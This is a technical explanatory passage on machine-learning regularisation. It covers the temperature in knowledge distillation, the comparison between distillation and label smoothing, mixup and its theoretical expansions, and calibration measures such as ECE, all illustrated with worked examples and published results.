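Gradient descent moves each logit against its gradient, so the hard label lowers the dog logit while the teacher's target raises it. Suppose the hard loss has a weight of 0.1 and the soft loss 0.9. At temperature 4 without the T² factor, the combined gradient for dog is +0.002, so the dog logit falls despite the hard label's small weight. With the factor, the gradient is −0.13, so the logit rises. *Understanding and Improving Knowledge Distillation* (2020) gives the combined gradient without the factor, so a developer who copies a value of λ from one paper or code library to another should check whether both include it.

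The factor keeps the balance between the two losses steady only when T is large compared with the logits. In this example, the scaled gradient for lorry is 0.040 at temperature 1, 0.421 at 4 and 0.624 at 20, and it approaches 0.667. In that limit, if the teacher's logits $v_k$ and the student's logits each average zero over the $K$ classes, the unscaled gradient is

$$\frac{z_k - v_k}{K T^2}$$

At high temperatures, the distillation loss has the same gradient as a squared difference between the student's and teacher's logits, so training amounts to copying the teacher's logits. At lower temperatures, the loss largely ignores classes to which both models give tiny probabilities. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* suggests that this may explain why intermediate temperatures worked well for its smallest students.

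### Regularisation or information

A teacher's probabilities could improve a student because they contain information about the image, or simply because they are soft, like the targets in label smoothing. Yuan, Tay and colleagues (2019) argued in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation via Label Smoothing Regularization* that softness matters at least as much as the information, partly because label smoothing amounts to distillation from a teacher with uniform outputs.

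Their first evidence came from poor teachers. A MobileNetV2 network reached 68.38% on CIFAR-100 with hard labels and 71.05% with a fully trained ResNet18 as its teacher. With a ResNet18 trained for only one epoch, which had an accuracy of 15.48%, the student still gained 2.27 percentage points over hard labels. This doesn't isolate the effect of regularisation, because 15% accuracy on 100 classes is well above chance and the teacher's outputs may already reflect which classes look alike.

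They also tested an invented "virtual teacher" that assigns 0.99 to the correct class and splits the rest equally among the others. They then softened these probabilities at a high temperature. This teacher contains no information about which classes resemble each other. The table gives accuracies on CIFAR-100.

| Student | Hard labels | Label smoothing | Trained teacher | Virtual teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
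| MobileNetV2 | 68.38% | 69.32% | 71.05% | 70.88% |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 70.34% | 70.83% | 72.05% | 72.09% |
| ResNet18 | 75.87% | 77.26% | 77.19% | 77.36% |

The virtual teacher did about as well as a trained one, so gains of this size don't require information about which classes resemble each other. It also did much better than label smoothing on the two smaller networks, although neither method provides that information. A real teacher's advantage over label smoothing therefore doesn't measure how much the information helps.

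A soft target can still produce a large logit gap, as it does with the virtual teacher. At temperature 20 and with 100 classes, the teacher's target for the correct class is only 0.016. But the student's softmax uses the same temperature, so a student that matches this target has a logit gap of ln 9,801, or 9.2. A student that matches label-smoothing targets with ε = 0.1 has a smaller gap, 6.8.

Sultan (2023), in *Knowledge Distillation ≈ Label Smoothing*, disputed the equivalence by showing that distillation does not necessarily reduce a student's confidence. He trained DistilBERT, a small language model, to classify text in four tasks, using the larger BERT as the teacher at temperature 1. For sentiment in film reviews, the average entropy of the student's predictions was 0.110 with hard labels, 0.445 with label smoothing and 0.059 with distillation. Distillation also lowered entropy in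 the other three tasks, because BERT was more confident than DistilBERT. When he swapped teacher and student, entropy rose in three of the four tasks. He used a single random seed, so the small differences in accuracy are unreliable, but the differences in entropy are large.

Three of Sultan's tasks have only two classes, so the teacher's probabilities can show which examples are ambiguous but not which wrong class is more plausible. Distillation from BERT improved accuracy on these tasks by 0.7 to 1.0 points, and resemblance between classes can't explain the gain.

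Other experiments show that teacher targets do carry information. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, a student learned from a teacher's outputs without ever seeing a 3. After the researchers raised its bias for that class, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. (They chose the size of the correction on the test set.)

In *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, Behrens and Zdeborová (2025) assigned three classes at random to points in a plane and trained a teacher until it had memorised them. They trained a student of the same size on the teacher's soft labels for 60% of the points. It classified about 50% of the remaining points correctly, whereas a student trained on hard labels stayed near chance, at about 30%. Regularisation can't help a student predict the random labels of points it hasn't seen, so the soft labels must have revealed part of the teacher's function.

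In *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019) compared students trained on a teacher's probabilities with students trained directly on equally soft smoothed labels. They measured softness as the average probability a target gives to wrong classes, and varied it by changing the temperature for the teacher's probabilities and the smoothing value for the labels. On CIFAR-10, students of a teacher trained on hard labels were always more accurate than students trained directly on smoothed labels. Students of a teacher trained on smoothed labels were no more accurate than the directly trained students, and sometimes less, even though their teacher was more accurate than the one trained on hard labels.

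Müller and colleagues attribute this to the lost class information. With hard labels, the images of a class form a broad cluster in the network's last layer of features, so some cat images lie closer to the dog images than others do. Label smoothing pulls each class into a tight cluster at equal distances from the other classes. A smoothed teacher therefore gives nearly the same output for every training image of a cat. On MNIST, replacing dropout with label smoothing reduced a teacher's test error from 0.67% to 0.59% but increased its student's from 0.74% to 0.91%.

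A student can still inherit the regularising effect of label smoothing from its teacher. *Solvable Model for Inheriting the Regularization through Knowledge Distillation* (2020) analyses a two-class problem and finds that a student whose teacher was trained on smoothed labels generalises almost exactly as well as one trained on smoothed labels directly. A two-class problem has only one wrong class for each example, so smoothing cannot erase information about similarities among wrong classes.

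### Overconfident teachers

A teacher that gives the correct class a probability of 0.9999 on every training image is supplying almost the same targets as hard labels. *Using Knowledge Distillation to improve interpretable models in a retail banking context* (2022) notes that distillation serves no purpose in this case. The teacher's outputs still contain information in the ratios between tiny probabilities. For example, the teacher might give one handwritten 2 a probability of one in a million of being a 3 and one in a billion of being a 7, and give another 2 the reverse. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* points out that such differences barely affect the cross-entropy at temperature 1.

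A higher temperature makes these differences visible again. If the example teacher's logits were three times as large (15, 9 and −3), it would give dog a probability of only 0.002 at temperature 1. At temperature 12, it would produce the same targets as the original teacher at temperature 4. But a student that matches those targets at temperature 12 also learns the tripled logits, so it gives cat a probability of 0.998 when deployed at temperature 1. Raising the training temperature therefore makes an overconfident teacher's targets more informative, but it does not make the student less confident. Training the teacher with label smoothing would limit its logits, but would also remove the information that Müller and colleagues found missing.

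Temperature can also affect how much a student learns from its teacher. Behrens and Zdeborová trained small transformers to add numbers modulo 113. At temperature 10, students with enough data copied the teacher's function, including the errors of teachers that had memorised examples without finding the rule. At temperature 0.1, the soft labels were nearly one-hot and the student's performance didn't depend on the teacher. Some of these students discovered the rule that their teacher had missed.

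Without tuning, ordinary distillation can also reduce accuracy. In *REDistill*, Týbl and Neumann (2026) tested 14 teacher–student pairs on CIFAR-100, using the same temperature and loss weights for every pair. In four pairs, the distilled student was 0.2 to 0.6 points less accurate than the same network trained without a teacher. They attribute such failures to noisy or overconfident teachers, but a temperature poorly suited to those pairs could have the same effect.

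### Mixing hard and soft labels in language models

A language model is also a classifier, choosing the next token (a word or part of a word) from a large vocabulary. *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation* (Wang, Lv Kacuila and colleagues, 2026) uses one token sampled from the teacher as the hard label and the teacher's whole distribution over next tokens as the soft label. Averaged over many samples, the hard-label loss has the same minimum as the soft-label loss, but the results can differ when data is limited and the student is small.

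The table shows average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks.

| Teacher and student | Hard only | Soft only | Fixed mixture | Best adaptive mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion to 1 billion parameters | 16.42% | 23.25% | 24.23% | 26.27% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion to 3 billion parameters | 52.45% | 51.87% | 53.56% | 55.16% |

Mixtures of soft and hard labels also achieved the best averages in mathematics and programming. On text written by the teacher, students trained on a mixture matched the teacher's probabilities less closely than students trained on soft labels alone, but they did better when generating text themselves. A student generating text has to continue from its own earlier tokens, including mistakes that never occur in the teacher's text. Wang and colleagues measure the resulting increase in error, called exposure bias, and find that adding hard labels reduces this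 bias by more than it worsens the fit to the teacher's probabilities.

Their explanation divides text into "bridges", such as a plus sign in a calculation, where one wrong token can ruin everything that follows, and "gardens", such as a choice between two similar adjectives, where several tokens would work. Soft labels leave some probability on harmful tokens, and the small risks add up. If each of 500 tokens has a 0.1% chance of ruining the text, only about 61% of texts avoid this. Hard labels concentrate the probability, which helps on bridges but reduces variety in gardens.

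One adaptive method sets the weight of the soft loss to 1 minus the teacher's highest probability, so hard labels get more weight when the teacher is confident. Reversing this rule made the results worse, which supports the explanation. The theory is weaker evidence because it shows that a mixture can lower an upper bound on exposure bias, but not that it lowers the bias itself. In these experiments, students trained on a mixture performed better and made more confident, lower-entropy predictions than students trained on soft labels alone.

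### Why a small student may need soft labels

In *A Theoretical Analysis of Soft-Label vs Hard-Label Training in Neural Networks*, Mandal, Lin and Srikant (2024) ask why a small network can learn from soft labels what it has difficulty learning from hard labels. Their student classifies inputs into two classes and has one hidden layer of $m$ neurons with ReLU activations, which replace negative values with zero. Training changes only the hidden layer's weights, and the network initially outputs zero for every input. The soft labels come from an idealised, infinitely wide version of the network. A margin γ describes how well that version separates the classes, so a small γ means a difficult problem.

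After each step of gradient descent, the algorithm pulls every neuron's weights back to within $B/\sqrt{m}$ of their initial values. For soft labels, $B = 1$ is enough. The hard-label proof uses a radius that grows in proportion to 1/γ. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the numbers of neurons that guarantee an average training error below $\epsilon$ are

$$m_{\text{soft}} \sim \frac{1}{\gamma^2 \epsilon}, \qquad m_{\text{hard}} \sim \frac{1}{\gamma^4}$$

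For γ = 0.1 and $\epsilon$ = 0.1, the soft-label requirement is ten times smaller. Mandal and colleagues explain that randomly initialised neurons already provide useful features, and that soft-label training preserves these features by keeping the weights close to their initial values.

The algorithm enforces this closeness, so the theorem doesn't show that ordinary training on soft labels would produce it. Both formulas also give sufficient numbers of neurons, so hard labels may need fewer than the proof requires. For a small enough $\epsilon$, the comparison reverses. The teacher's logits are also unusually small. Inputs have length at most 1, and a random neuron is inactive on any given input half the time, so the teacher's logit can't exceed 0.5 and its probability for the correct class can't exceed 0.62. A student can produce such small logits without its weights changing much. The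 theorem doesn't cover a typical trained teacher, whose logits are much larger.

The experiments fit the prediction that soft labels help most when the task is hard and the student is small. Mandal and colleagues trained students to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. Students with four hidden neurons reached 88.84% accuracy with hard labels and 95.62% with soft ones. After the researchers removed the easily confused digits 1, 4, 7 and 9, these students reached 93.04% and 95.83%. With eight neurons and all the digits, soft labels raised accuracy by only 0.8 points.

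### What the teacher's outputs leave free

Like smoothed labels, a teacher's outputs at the training points don't determine the student's input gradients, even if the student matches them perfectly. Suppose that inputs lie on a line with training points at the whole numbers, and that the teacher's logit margin is 2 everywhere. A student with the margin

$$2 + 3\sin(\pi x)$$

agrees with the teacher at every training point, since the sine is zero there. The two models are equally confident on the training data, and the distillation loss is at its minimum. But the slope of the teacher's margin is 0, while the student's has a magnitude of 9.4 at these points. The teacher has no decision boundary at all, whereas the student's lies 0.23 from the training point at $x = 1$.

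In Behrens and Zdeborová's experiments with random labels, trained ReLU networks could also fit all the soft labels on the training points without matching the teacher elsewhere. The student switched to the teacher's function only when there was enough data to identify the teacher, and its accuracy on the held-out points then rose suddenly.

A developer can constrain the student's slopes by also querying the teacher near the training points. If the student and teacher have the same logits at $x$ and at $x + h$, they have the same average slopes between those points. This constrains the slopes in only one direction, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 independent directions. A student that copied all of its teacher's slopes would also copy any steep ones, so its robustness would depend on the teacher's.

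These results don't establish whether ordinary distillation makes students' input gradients smaller or larger in practice. Yuan and colleagues, Müller and colleagues, Sultan, and Behrens and Zdeborová compared models by their accuracy, confidence or agreement with the teacher, not by their input gradients. A direct test would compare the input gradient of the logit margin on the same held-out images for the teacher, its student, and a network with the student's architecture trained on hard labels.

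## Training on mixed examples with mixup

Label smoothing and ordinary distillation give the network targets only at the training images, which leaves its slopes around those images largely unconstrained. Mixup adds targets between the training images by training the network on blends of two images, with their targets blended in the same proportions.

### The algorithm

At each training step, the program

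1. draws a weight λ between 0 and 1 from the Beta(α, α) distribution;
2. pairs each example in the batch with a random partner, usually by shuffling a copy of the batch;
3. blends the two inputs and their hard labels with the same weights:

$$\tilde x = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde y = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j$$

4. takes an ordinary gradient step on the cross-entropy between the network's output and $\tilde y$.

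After training, the network classifies unmixed images as usual.

The parameter α sets the strength of the mixing. At α = 1, every value of λ is equally likely, and one image has at least 90% of the weight in 20% of the blends. At α = 0.2, most values of λ lie near 0 or 1, so that share rises to 67%. Mixup approaches ordinary training as α approaches 0, and the blends approach half-and-half as α grows without limit.

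Zhang and colleagues used α = 1 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-100, mixup reduced the test error of an 18-layer network from 25.6% to 21.1%. On ImageNet, α values from 0.1 to 0.4 improved accuracy, while large values caused underfitting.

### Why mixup constrains slopes

Suppose a cat photograph and a lorry photograph are a distance $d$ apart. A blend with 70% cat has a target of 0.7 for cat, and a blend with 60% cat has a target of 0.6. The two blends are 0.1$d$ apart, so a network that matches both targets lowers its cat probability at an average rate of 1/$d$ between them. The same holds for any two blends on the line between the photographs, so if the network matches every target, its cat probability falls at a constant rate of 1/$d$. Any function that falls from 1 to 0 over that distance must be at least this steep somewhere.

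Label smoothing allows the probability to stay level and then drop sharply, but mixup penalizes such a drop. At α = 1, a network that kept the cat probability at 0.999 up to the midpoint and then dropped it to 0.001 would have an average loss of 1.73 on these blends, compared with 0.50 for a network that matched the targets.

A straight line in probability is not a straight line in the logits. For a network that matches the targets, the cat logit minus the lorry logit is $\ln(\lambda/(1-\lambda))$, and its slope is

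$$\frac{1}{d\,\lambda(1-\lambda)}$$

This is 4/$d$ at the midpoint and 11/$d$ at λ = 0.9, and it grows without limit as the blend approaches either photograph. Blends of two cat photographs also keep the hard label for cat. Unlike smoothed targets, mixup targets therefore set no finite optimum for the logits at the training images. In practice, a network that can't change its logits sharply enough has to compromise between the hard targets at the images and the soft targets nearby.

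Mixup works well only when the label changes with the blend. Zhang and colleagues tested the alternatives in the table with an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10. Each figure is the lowest test error among the settings they tried, which slightly favours the methods tested with more settings.

| Training method | Test error |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 5.18% |
| Gaussian noise added to the inputs | 5.04% |
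| Label smoothing | 5.02% |
| Blended inputs, hard label of the image with more weight | 5.17% |
| Blended inputs, smoothed version of that label | 4.98% |
| Mixup with one of the 200 nearest neighbours | 4.98% |
| Mixup with a random partner | 4.24% |

Blending the inputs and softening the labels independently gave only a small improvement. Mixing examples with near neighbours helped much less than mixing them with random examples.

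### The second-order expansion

*How Does Mixup Help with Robustness and Generalization?* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2020), by a different group from mixup's inventors, derives an approximation that shows which slopes mixup penalises. The derivation first removes the soft labels. Cross-entropy is linear in the target, so the loss for a target of 0.7 cat and 0.3 lorry equals the average loss for a random hard label that is cat with probability 0.7 and lorry with 0.3. Mixup therefore has the same expected loss as keeping an example's hard label and moving its input a random fraction 1 − λ of the way towards another training input.

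An example supplies the label more often when it has more weight in the blend. In the rewritten procedure, λ therefore follows the distribution Beta(α + 1, α), which favours values near 1. The averages that matter are

$$a_1 = \mathbb{E}[1-\lambda] = \frac{\alpha}{2\alpha+1}, \qquad a_2 = \mathbb{E}[(1-\lambda)^2] = \frac{\alpha}{2(2\alpha+1)}$$

At α = 1 they are 1/3 and 1/6, and at α = 0.2 they are about 0.14 and 0.07. They stay below 1/2 and 1/4 no matter how large α is.

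The next step treats 1 − λ as small and expands the loss to second order. For two classes, let $f$ be the logit of class 1, $p$ its probability and $y$ the label, 1 or 0. The mixup loss is then approximately the ordinary loss plus three terms:

$$R_1 = \frac{a_1}{n}\sum_i (p_i-y_i)\,\nabla f(x_i)^\top(\bar x - x_i)$$

$$R_2 = \frac{a_2}{2n}\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\;\mathbb{E}_r\!\left[\left(\nabla f(x_i)^\top(r-x_i)\right)^2\right]$$

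$$R_3 = \frac{a_2}{2n}\sum_i (p_i-y_i)\;\mathbb{E}_r\!\left[(r-x_i)^\top\nabla^2 f(x_i)\,(r-x_i)\right]$$

Here $\bar x$ is the average training input and $r$ is a training input drawn at random.

$R_1$ depends on the slope of the logit towards the average input. For an example of class 1, the residual $p - y$ is negative, so the term is positive if the logit falls on the way to the average and negative if it rises. It therefore penalises a model whose correct logit falls quickly in that direction, but it can also reward one whose correct logit rises steeply.

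$R_2$ is the gradient penalty. It squares the change in the logit that the gradient predicts between $x_i$ and each other training input, so it penalises steep slopes in the directions of those inputs, whether positive or negative. It does not penalise slopes perpendicular to all those directions. Zhang, Deng and colleagues show that a penalty restricted in this way can give linear models a better generalisation bound, because the bound depends on the number of dimensions in which the data vary rather than the number of input values. However, attackers can also change inputs in directions in which the data do not vary, where the penalty does not limit the slope.

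$R_3$ penalises downward curvature of the correct logit in the direction of other training inputs and rewards upward curvature. The term vanishes for networks with ReLU activations, because their second derivative is zero almost everywhere.

The factor $p(1-p)$ in the gradient penalty is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5, 0.048 at 0.95 and 0.001 at 0.999. The other two terms contain the residual, which also shrinks as the model becomes confident in the correct class. According to this expansion, mixup barely constrains the slopes at confidently classified examples unless those slopes are very steep.

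### A bound on the adversarial loss

Zhang, Deng and colleagues use the expansion to connect mixup with robustness. Their theorem covers two-class models with the following properties:

- The model classifies every training example correctly.
- Its logit satisfies $f(x) = \nabla f(x)^\top x$ and has no curvature. Linear models without an intercept meet this condition, as do networks with ReLU activations and no bias terms, almost everywhere.
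- Every training input has a length of at least $c\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is now the number of input values.

The argument also relies on training inputs that average to zero. Otherwise, $R_1$ can be negative and the bound can fail.

Under these conditions, the approximate mixup loss is at least as large as a second-order approximation of the loss under attack. The attacker may move each input by a Euclidean distance of up to $\epsilon\sqrt d$, where

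$$\epsilon = a_1\, c\, \min_i \left|\cos(\nabla f(x_i), x_i)\right|$$

Reducing the mixup loss therefore reduces an upper bound on the approximate adversarial loss. The result also covers attacks that change each input value by at most $\epsilon$, since the whole change then has a length of at most $\epsilon\sqrt d$.

The proof compares the terms one by one. With centred inputs and correct predictions, $R_1$ contributes $a_1|p_i-y_i||f(x_i)|$ for each example. To first order, an attack of length $\eta$ raises the loss by $\eta|p_i-y_i|\|\nabla f(x_i)\|$. The two are equal when

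$$\eta = a_1\,\frac{|f(x_i)|}{\|\nabla f(x_i)\|}$$

and $R_2$ is then large enough to cover the second-order part of the attack.

For a linear model, the fraction in this formula is the distance from the input to the decision boundary. The theorem therefore covers attacks that go at most a third of the way to the boundary at α = 1, and at most 14% of the way at α = 0.2. Such attacks can raise the loss but can't change the prediction. The same is true of a ReLU network as long as its gradient stays constant along the way. The bound is about how much a small perturbation reduces confidence, so it doesn't imply higher robust accuracy.

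The guaranteed radius also depends on the trained model. In an experiment with 100 random points in ten dimensions, training raised the smallest cosine from 0.00002 to 0.061, although the cosine exceeded 0.8 for several points. At α = 1, a smallest cosine of 0.061 gives a radius of about 2% of the length of the shortest input. Zhang, Deng and colleagues limit their claim to small attacks, which they associate with single-step methods. This fits the original mixup paper's ImageNet results, where mixup's advantage under FGSM almost disappeared under a ten-step attack.

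### Shrunken data and structured noise

Carratino, Cissé and colleagues (2020), in *On Mixup Regularization*, rewrite mixup in a different way. They name the image with more weight first, so its weight θ is always between 0.5 and 1, with an average of $\bar\theta$. They prove that mixup is equivalent to training on modified examples

$$\tilde x_i = \bar x + \bar\theta\,(x_i - \bar x), \qquad \tilde y_i = \bar y + \bar\theta\,(y_i - \bar y)$$

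with random noise added to both the input and the label. The noise averages zero. The modification shrinks every input towards the average input and every label towards the average label.

The average weight $\bar\theta$ is 0.75 at α = 1 and 0.90 at α = 0.2. If all classes are equally common, shrinking the labels is label smoothing with ε = 1 − $\bar\theta$. Mixup therefore includes label smoothing with ε = 0.25 at α = 1 and about 0.1, the usual value, at α = 0.2.

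The input noise and the label noise are correlated because the same partner example and mixing weight determine both. When the noise moves a cat photograph towards a photograph of a lorry, it also moves the label towards "lorry". Noise on the inputs alone would favour a flat function, but with correlated noise the penalty is smallest when the network's Jacobian matches the slopes of a linear model fitted to the data.

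This penalty also includes a factor that shrinks as the model's predictions become confident. Carratino and colleagues argue that the smoothed labels prevent extreme predictions at the modified training points, which keeps the penalty active even for easy examples. On this account, mixing the inputs flattens the model effectively only because mixing the labels limits the model's confidence.

We can test both expansions on the earlier two-point classifier, which has class 1 at $x = 1$, class 0 at $x = -1$ and a logit of $wx$. The table compares the losses at α = 1.

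| Slope w | Ordinary loss | Exact mixup loss | Expansion by Zhang, Deng and colleagues | Expansion by Carratino and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.313 | 0.440 | 0.436 | 0.440 |
| 2 | 0.127 | 0.320 | 0.276 | 0.316 |
| 3.5 | 0.030 | 0.274 | 0.122 | 0.256 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.293 | 0.046 | 0.261 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 0.458 | 0.001 | 0.420 |

The exact mixup loss is lowest at a slope of 3.54. Mixup therefore stops the slope growth that hard labels cause, though it gives a larger slope than the 2.94 from label smoothing with ε = 0.1. The expansion around the shrunken points is lowest at a slope of about 4.0, but the expansion around the original points has no finite optimum because its value keeps falling towards zero as the slope grows.

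The difference arises because 1 − λ isn't small. Blends extend all the way to the other class, where a steep model is confident in the wrong label, and an expansion around the original point doesn't account for this. Zhang, Deng and colleagues found that their approximation closely matched the mixup loss on a two-dimensional dataset, so it can be accurate for some models. But their adversarial bound depends on the same approximation, which is poor in this example when the model is steep.

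Carratino and colleagues tested their approximate loss by training a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10. They left out the curvature term because it made training unstable, and the training and test curves were similar to those of mixup.

The analysis also suggests a change at test time. Because the network was trained on shrunken inputs and labels, the developer can shrink each test image in the same way and then divide the logits by $\bar\theta$. For a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet with α = 0.5, these two steps raised accuracy from 77.66% to 77.80%. With balanced classes, the division sharpens the probabilities without changing the predicted class, so any gain in accuracy comes from shrinking the image.

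### When mixup changes the optimum

Mixup does not change the solution of an ordinary linear regression with an intercept and squared loss. Carratino and colleagues proved this, and *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues, 2026) gives a short derivation. At α = 1, the mixup loss is two-thirds of the ordinary loss plus one-third of the squared average error. The ordinary solution has an average error of zero, so it minimises both parts. For the same reason, adding mixup to label smoothing has no effect on a linear classifier trained with squared loss.

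Hanselle and colleagues show that with cross-entropy, the optimum of ordinary training can differ from the mixup optimum. Their dataset has four observations at $x = -1$, one of them in class 1, and four at $x = 1$, three of them in class 1. A logistic model with logit $wx$ fits these frequencies exactly when $w = \ln 3 \approx 1.099$, and ordinary training converges to this value. Between the two inputs, the average mixup target for class 1 rises linearly from 1/4 to 3/4. The fitted probability follows an S-shaped curve that lies above this line for positive $x$ and below it for negative $x$. Reducing $w$ can bring the curve closer to the line and so lower the mixup loss.

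Solving for the new optimum at α = 1 gives a slope of about 1.087, only 1% lower, and the decision boundary stays at zero. In the separable example, mixup replaced an infinite slope with 3.54. Mixup may therefore flatten a model noticeably when hard labels would make its logits grow without limit, but only slightly when the data already limit them.

Their second example has points at −1, 0 and 1 with values 1, 0 and 1. A model $b + wx^2$ trained with squared loss can fit all three exactly, with $b = 0$ and $w = 1$. Mixup training gives a different solution because blending the two outer points produces inputs at and around the middle point with a target of 1. At α = 1, the mixup optimum is $b = 0.35$ and $w = 0.70$, so the prediction at the middle point rises from 0 to 0.35.

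With the same data, mixup can move the decision boundary closer to a training point. Suppose the values are class labels and a flexible classifier matches the average mixup target everywhere between the points. For $x$ between 0 and 1, blends of 0 and 1, which have a target of $x$, are twice as common as blends of −1 and 1, which have a target of 1. The average target is therefore $(1 + 2x)/3$, which reaches one half at $x = 0.25$. This puts the boundary half as far from the middle point as the midpoint between the classes, $x = 0.5$. If the classifier trained only on half-and-half blends, two-thirds of its examples at $x = 0$ would have the label 1, and it would misclassify the middle point.

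Such collisions are probably rarer among photographs, because a blend of two images in a space with thousands of dimensions seldom lands near a third. Zhang and colleagues trained a model only on equal blends of CIFAR-10 images and still got a very low training error on the real images, but on ImageNet the training error rose significantly.

### Gradients between CIFAR-10 images

Zhang and colleagues compared two networks with the same architecture, one trained with mixup and one without, on blends of two randomly chosen CIFAR-10 training images. The mixup network had smaller gradient norms and less often predicted a class that belonged to neither image.

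This is direct evidence that mixup changes the function between training points, but the comparison favours mixup. The mixup network was trained on blended images like these, while the ordinary network had never seen any. The gradients may also be those of the loss with blended labels. In that case, the mixup network's gradients would be small partly because its predictions are close to those labels.

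Zhang and colleagues attribute the robustness of mixup to a penalty on the loss gradient along "the most plausible directions", meaning those towards other training images. But an adversarial perturbation can usually succeed without pointing towards another image. A stronger test would measure the gradient of the logit margin in all directions, both at unmixed test images and at images an attacker has already perturbed.

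### Training time and network size

Training for too long can undo some of the benefit of mixup, at least when many labels are wrong. Zhang and colleagues replaced 80% of the CIFAR-10 training labels with random ones. With ordinary training, the test error fell to 36.5% and then rose to 73.9% by the end of the run, as the network memorised the false labels. With mixup at α = 32, it rose from a minimum of 25.3% to 30.9%. When only 20% of the labels were random, the error with mixup at α = 8 rose from 5.9% to 6.4%.

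Training too long could also hurt when the labels are correct, because it brings the network closer to the mixup optimum, which can have a badly placed boundary, as in the three-point example. Zhang and colleagues did not see such a decline on ImageNet. Increasing the training time from 90 to 200 epochs reduced the error of a 50-layer mixup network from 23.3% to 22.1%, while the error of the ordinary network stayed at about 23.5%. The mixup loss is not useful for deciding when to stop, since it can't reach zero even for a perfect fit. A developer can instead save the network at regular intervals and choose the version with the best accuracy on unmixed validation images.

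Small networks may have too little capacity to benefit from mixup. On a dataset of spoken commands, mixup at α = 0.2 reduced the test error of VGG-11 from 4.6% to 3.4% but raised the error of LeNet, a smaller network, from 10.3% to 11.3%.

### Mixup-trained teachers

Training a teacher with mixup may make its students less accurate, even if the teacher itself improves. Choi, Jeon and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Role of Mixup in Knowledge Distillation*, trained a 56-layer student on CIFAR-100 with teachers of 20 to 110 layers. At temperature 4, students of mixup-trained teachers were less accurate than students of ordinary teachers, whether or not the student also used mixup. This happened even when the mixup-trained teacher was more accurate than the ordinary one.

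With a 110-layer teacher, a student reached 74.98% accuracy when neither network was trained with mixup and 73.92% when both were. Because both networks' training changed, the 1.06-point drop doesn't isolate the effect of training the teacher with mixup.

Choi and colleagues attribute the loss to targets that are too soft. A mixup-trained teacher already gives soft outputs, and a high temperature flattens them further. For example, suppose mixup halved the example teacher's logits from 5, 3 and −1 to 2.5, 1.5 and −0.5. At temperature 4, its targets for cat, dog and lorry would change from 0.547, 0.331 and 0.122 to 0.444, 0.346 and 0.210. Lowering the temperature to 2 would restore the original targets. In line with this explanation, the students of mixup-trained teachers did better at temperature 1 than at temperature 4.

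They also point to the teacher's features. Mixup spread out the features of similar classes, such as boy, girl and baby, while keeping dissimilar classes apart. Müller and colleagues found that label smoothing also produced worse students, but it had nearly the opposite effect on the teacher's features, pulling each class into a tight cluster. So how tightly a teacher clusters its features can't by itself explain how well it teaches.

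Choi and colleagues propose two remedies. The first, partial mixup, blends only some of the examples in each batch, for instance 10%, and leaves the rest unchanged. They report that students trained this way do as well as or better than those trained with full mixup. The second divides each network's logits by their own standard deviation before the softmax, so the developer no longer has to choose a temperature. The student then matches the relative sizes of the teacher's logits but not their scale, so this loss no longer transfers the teacher's confidence.

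## Measuring overconfidence

Soft labels usually lower a model's confidence, which is an improvement only if the confidence was too high. Developers need several measures to check whether it was, because each one misses something.

### From mean confidence to entropy

The simplest measure is mean confidence minus accuracy on held-out data. A positive value means that the model is overconfident on average and a negative one that it is underconfident. But errors in opposite directions can cancel, as in this invented example with 100 test images:

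| Confidence range | Images | Correct | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 20 | 14 | 0.55 | 0.70 | −0.15 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 30 | 21 | 0.75 | 0.70 | +0.05 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 50 | 44 | 0.95 | 0.88 | +0.07 |

Overall, mean confidence is 0.81 and accuracy 0.79, so the difference is only 0.02. The expected calibration error (ECE) avoids the cancellation. It divides the predictions into bins by confidence, takes the absolute gap in each bin and weights it by the bin's share of the images:

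$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\left|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\right| = 0.2 \times 0.15 + 0.3 \times 0.05 + 0.5 \times 0.07 = 0.08$$

The result depends on the bins. A single bin would give 0.02 here, while very small bins would give mostly noise, since a bin with one image has an accuracy of 0 or 1. Guo and colleagues use 15 bins of equal width, but other papers use 10, so small differences between papers mean little.

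ECE also doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. *On Mixup Training* (Thulasidasan, Chennupati and colleagues, 2019) therefore added an overconfidence error, which counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy and gives more weight to those with higher confidence. A low ECE doesn't mean that a model is useful, either. If ten classes are equally common, a model that gives each class a probability of 0.1 for every image has an ECE of zero but an accuracy of 10%.

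Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average hard-label cross-entropy on held-out data. In expectation, it is lowest only when the model outputs the true class probabilities, so it reflects both accuracy and calibration, but a lower NLL doesn't show which improved. A few confident mistakes can dominate it. A single example whose true class is given a probability of 0.001 adds 6.9 to the total, as much as nearly 700 correct predictions made with a probability of 0.99.

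Predictive entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the classes. The outputs (0.7, 0.3, 0) and (0.7, 0.15, 0.15) have the same confidence, but their entropies are 0.61 and 0.82. Entropy is computed without labels, so it also works on images that belong to none of the classes, but it can't show whether the model's uncertainty is justified.

### When soft labels lower confidence too far

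A network that fits smoothed targets with 10 classes and ε = 0.1 gives the correct class a probability of 0.91. If it were equally confident in its predictions on test images and classified 97% of them correctly, its confidence would be about six percentage points too low.

ECE can reveal underconfidence when combined with accuracy, even though it has no sign. Confidence can't exceed 1, so a bin's confidence can exceed its accuracy by at most the bin's error rate. Overconfident bins therefore can't contribute more to the ECE than the model's overall error rate, and any ECE above that rate must come from underconfident bins.

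Thulasidasan and colleagues report these results for an 18-layer network:

| Training method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 ECE | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
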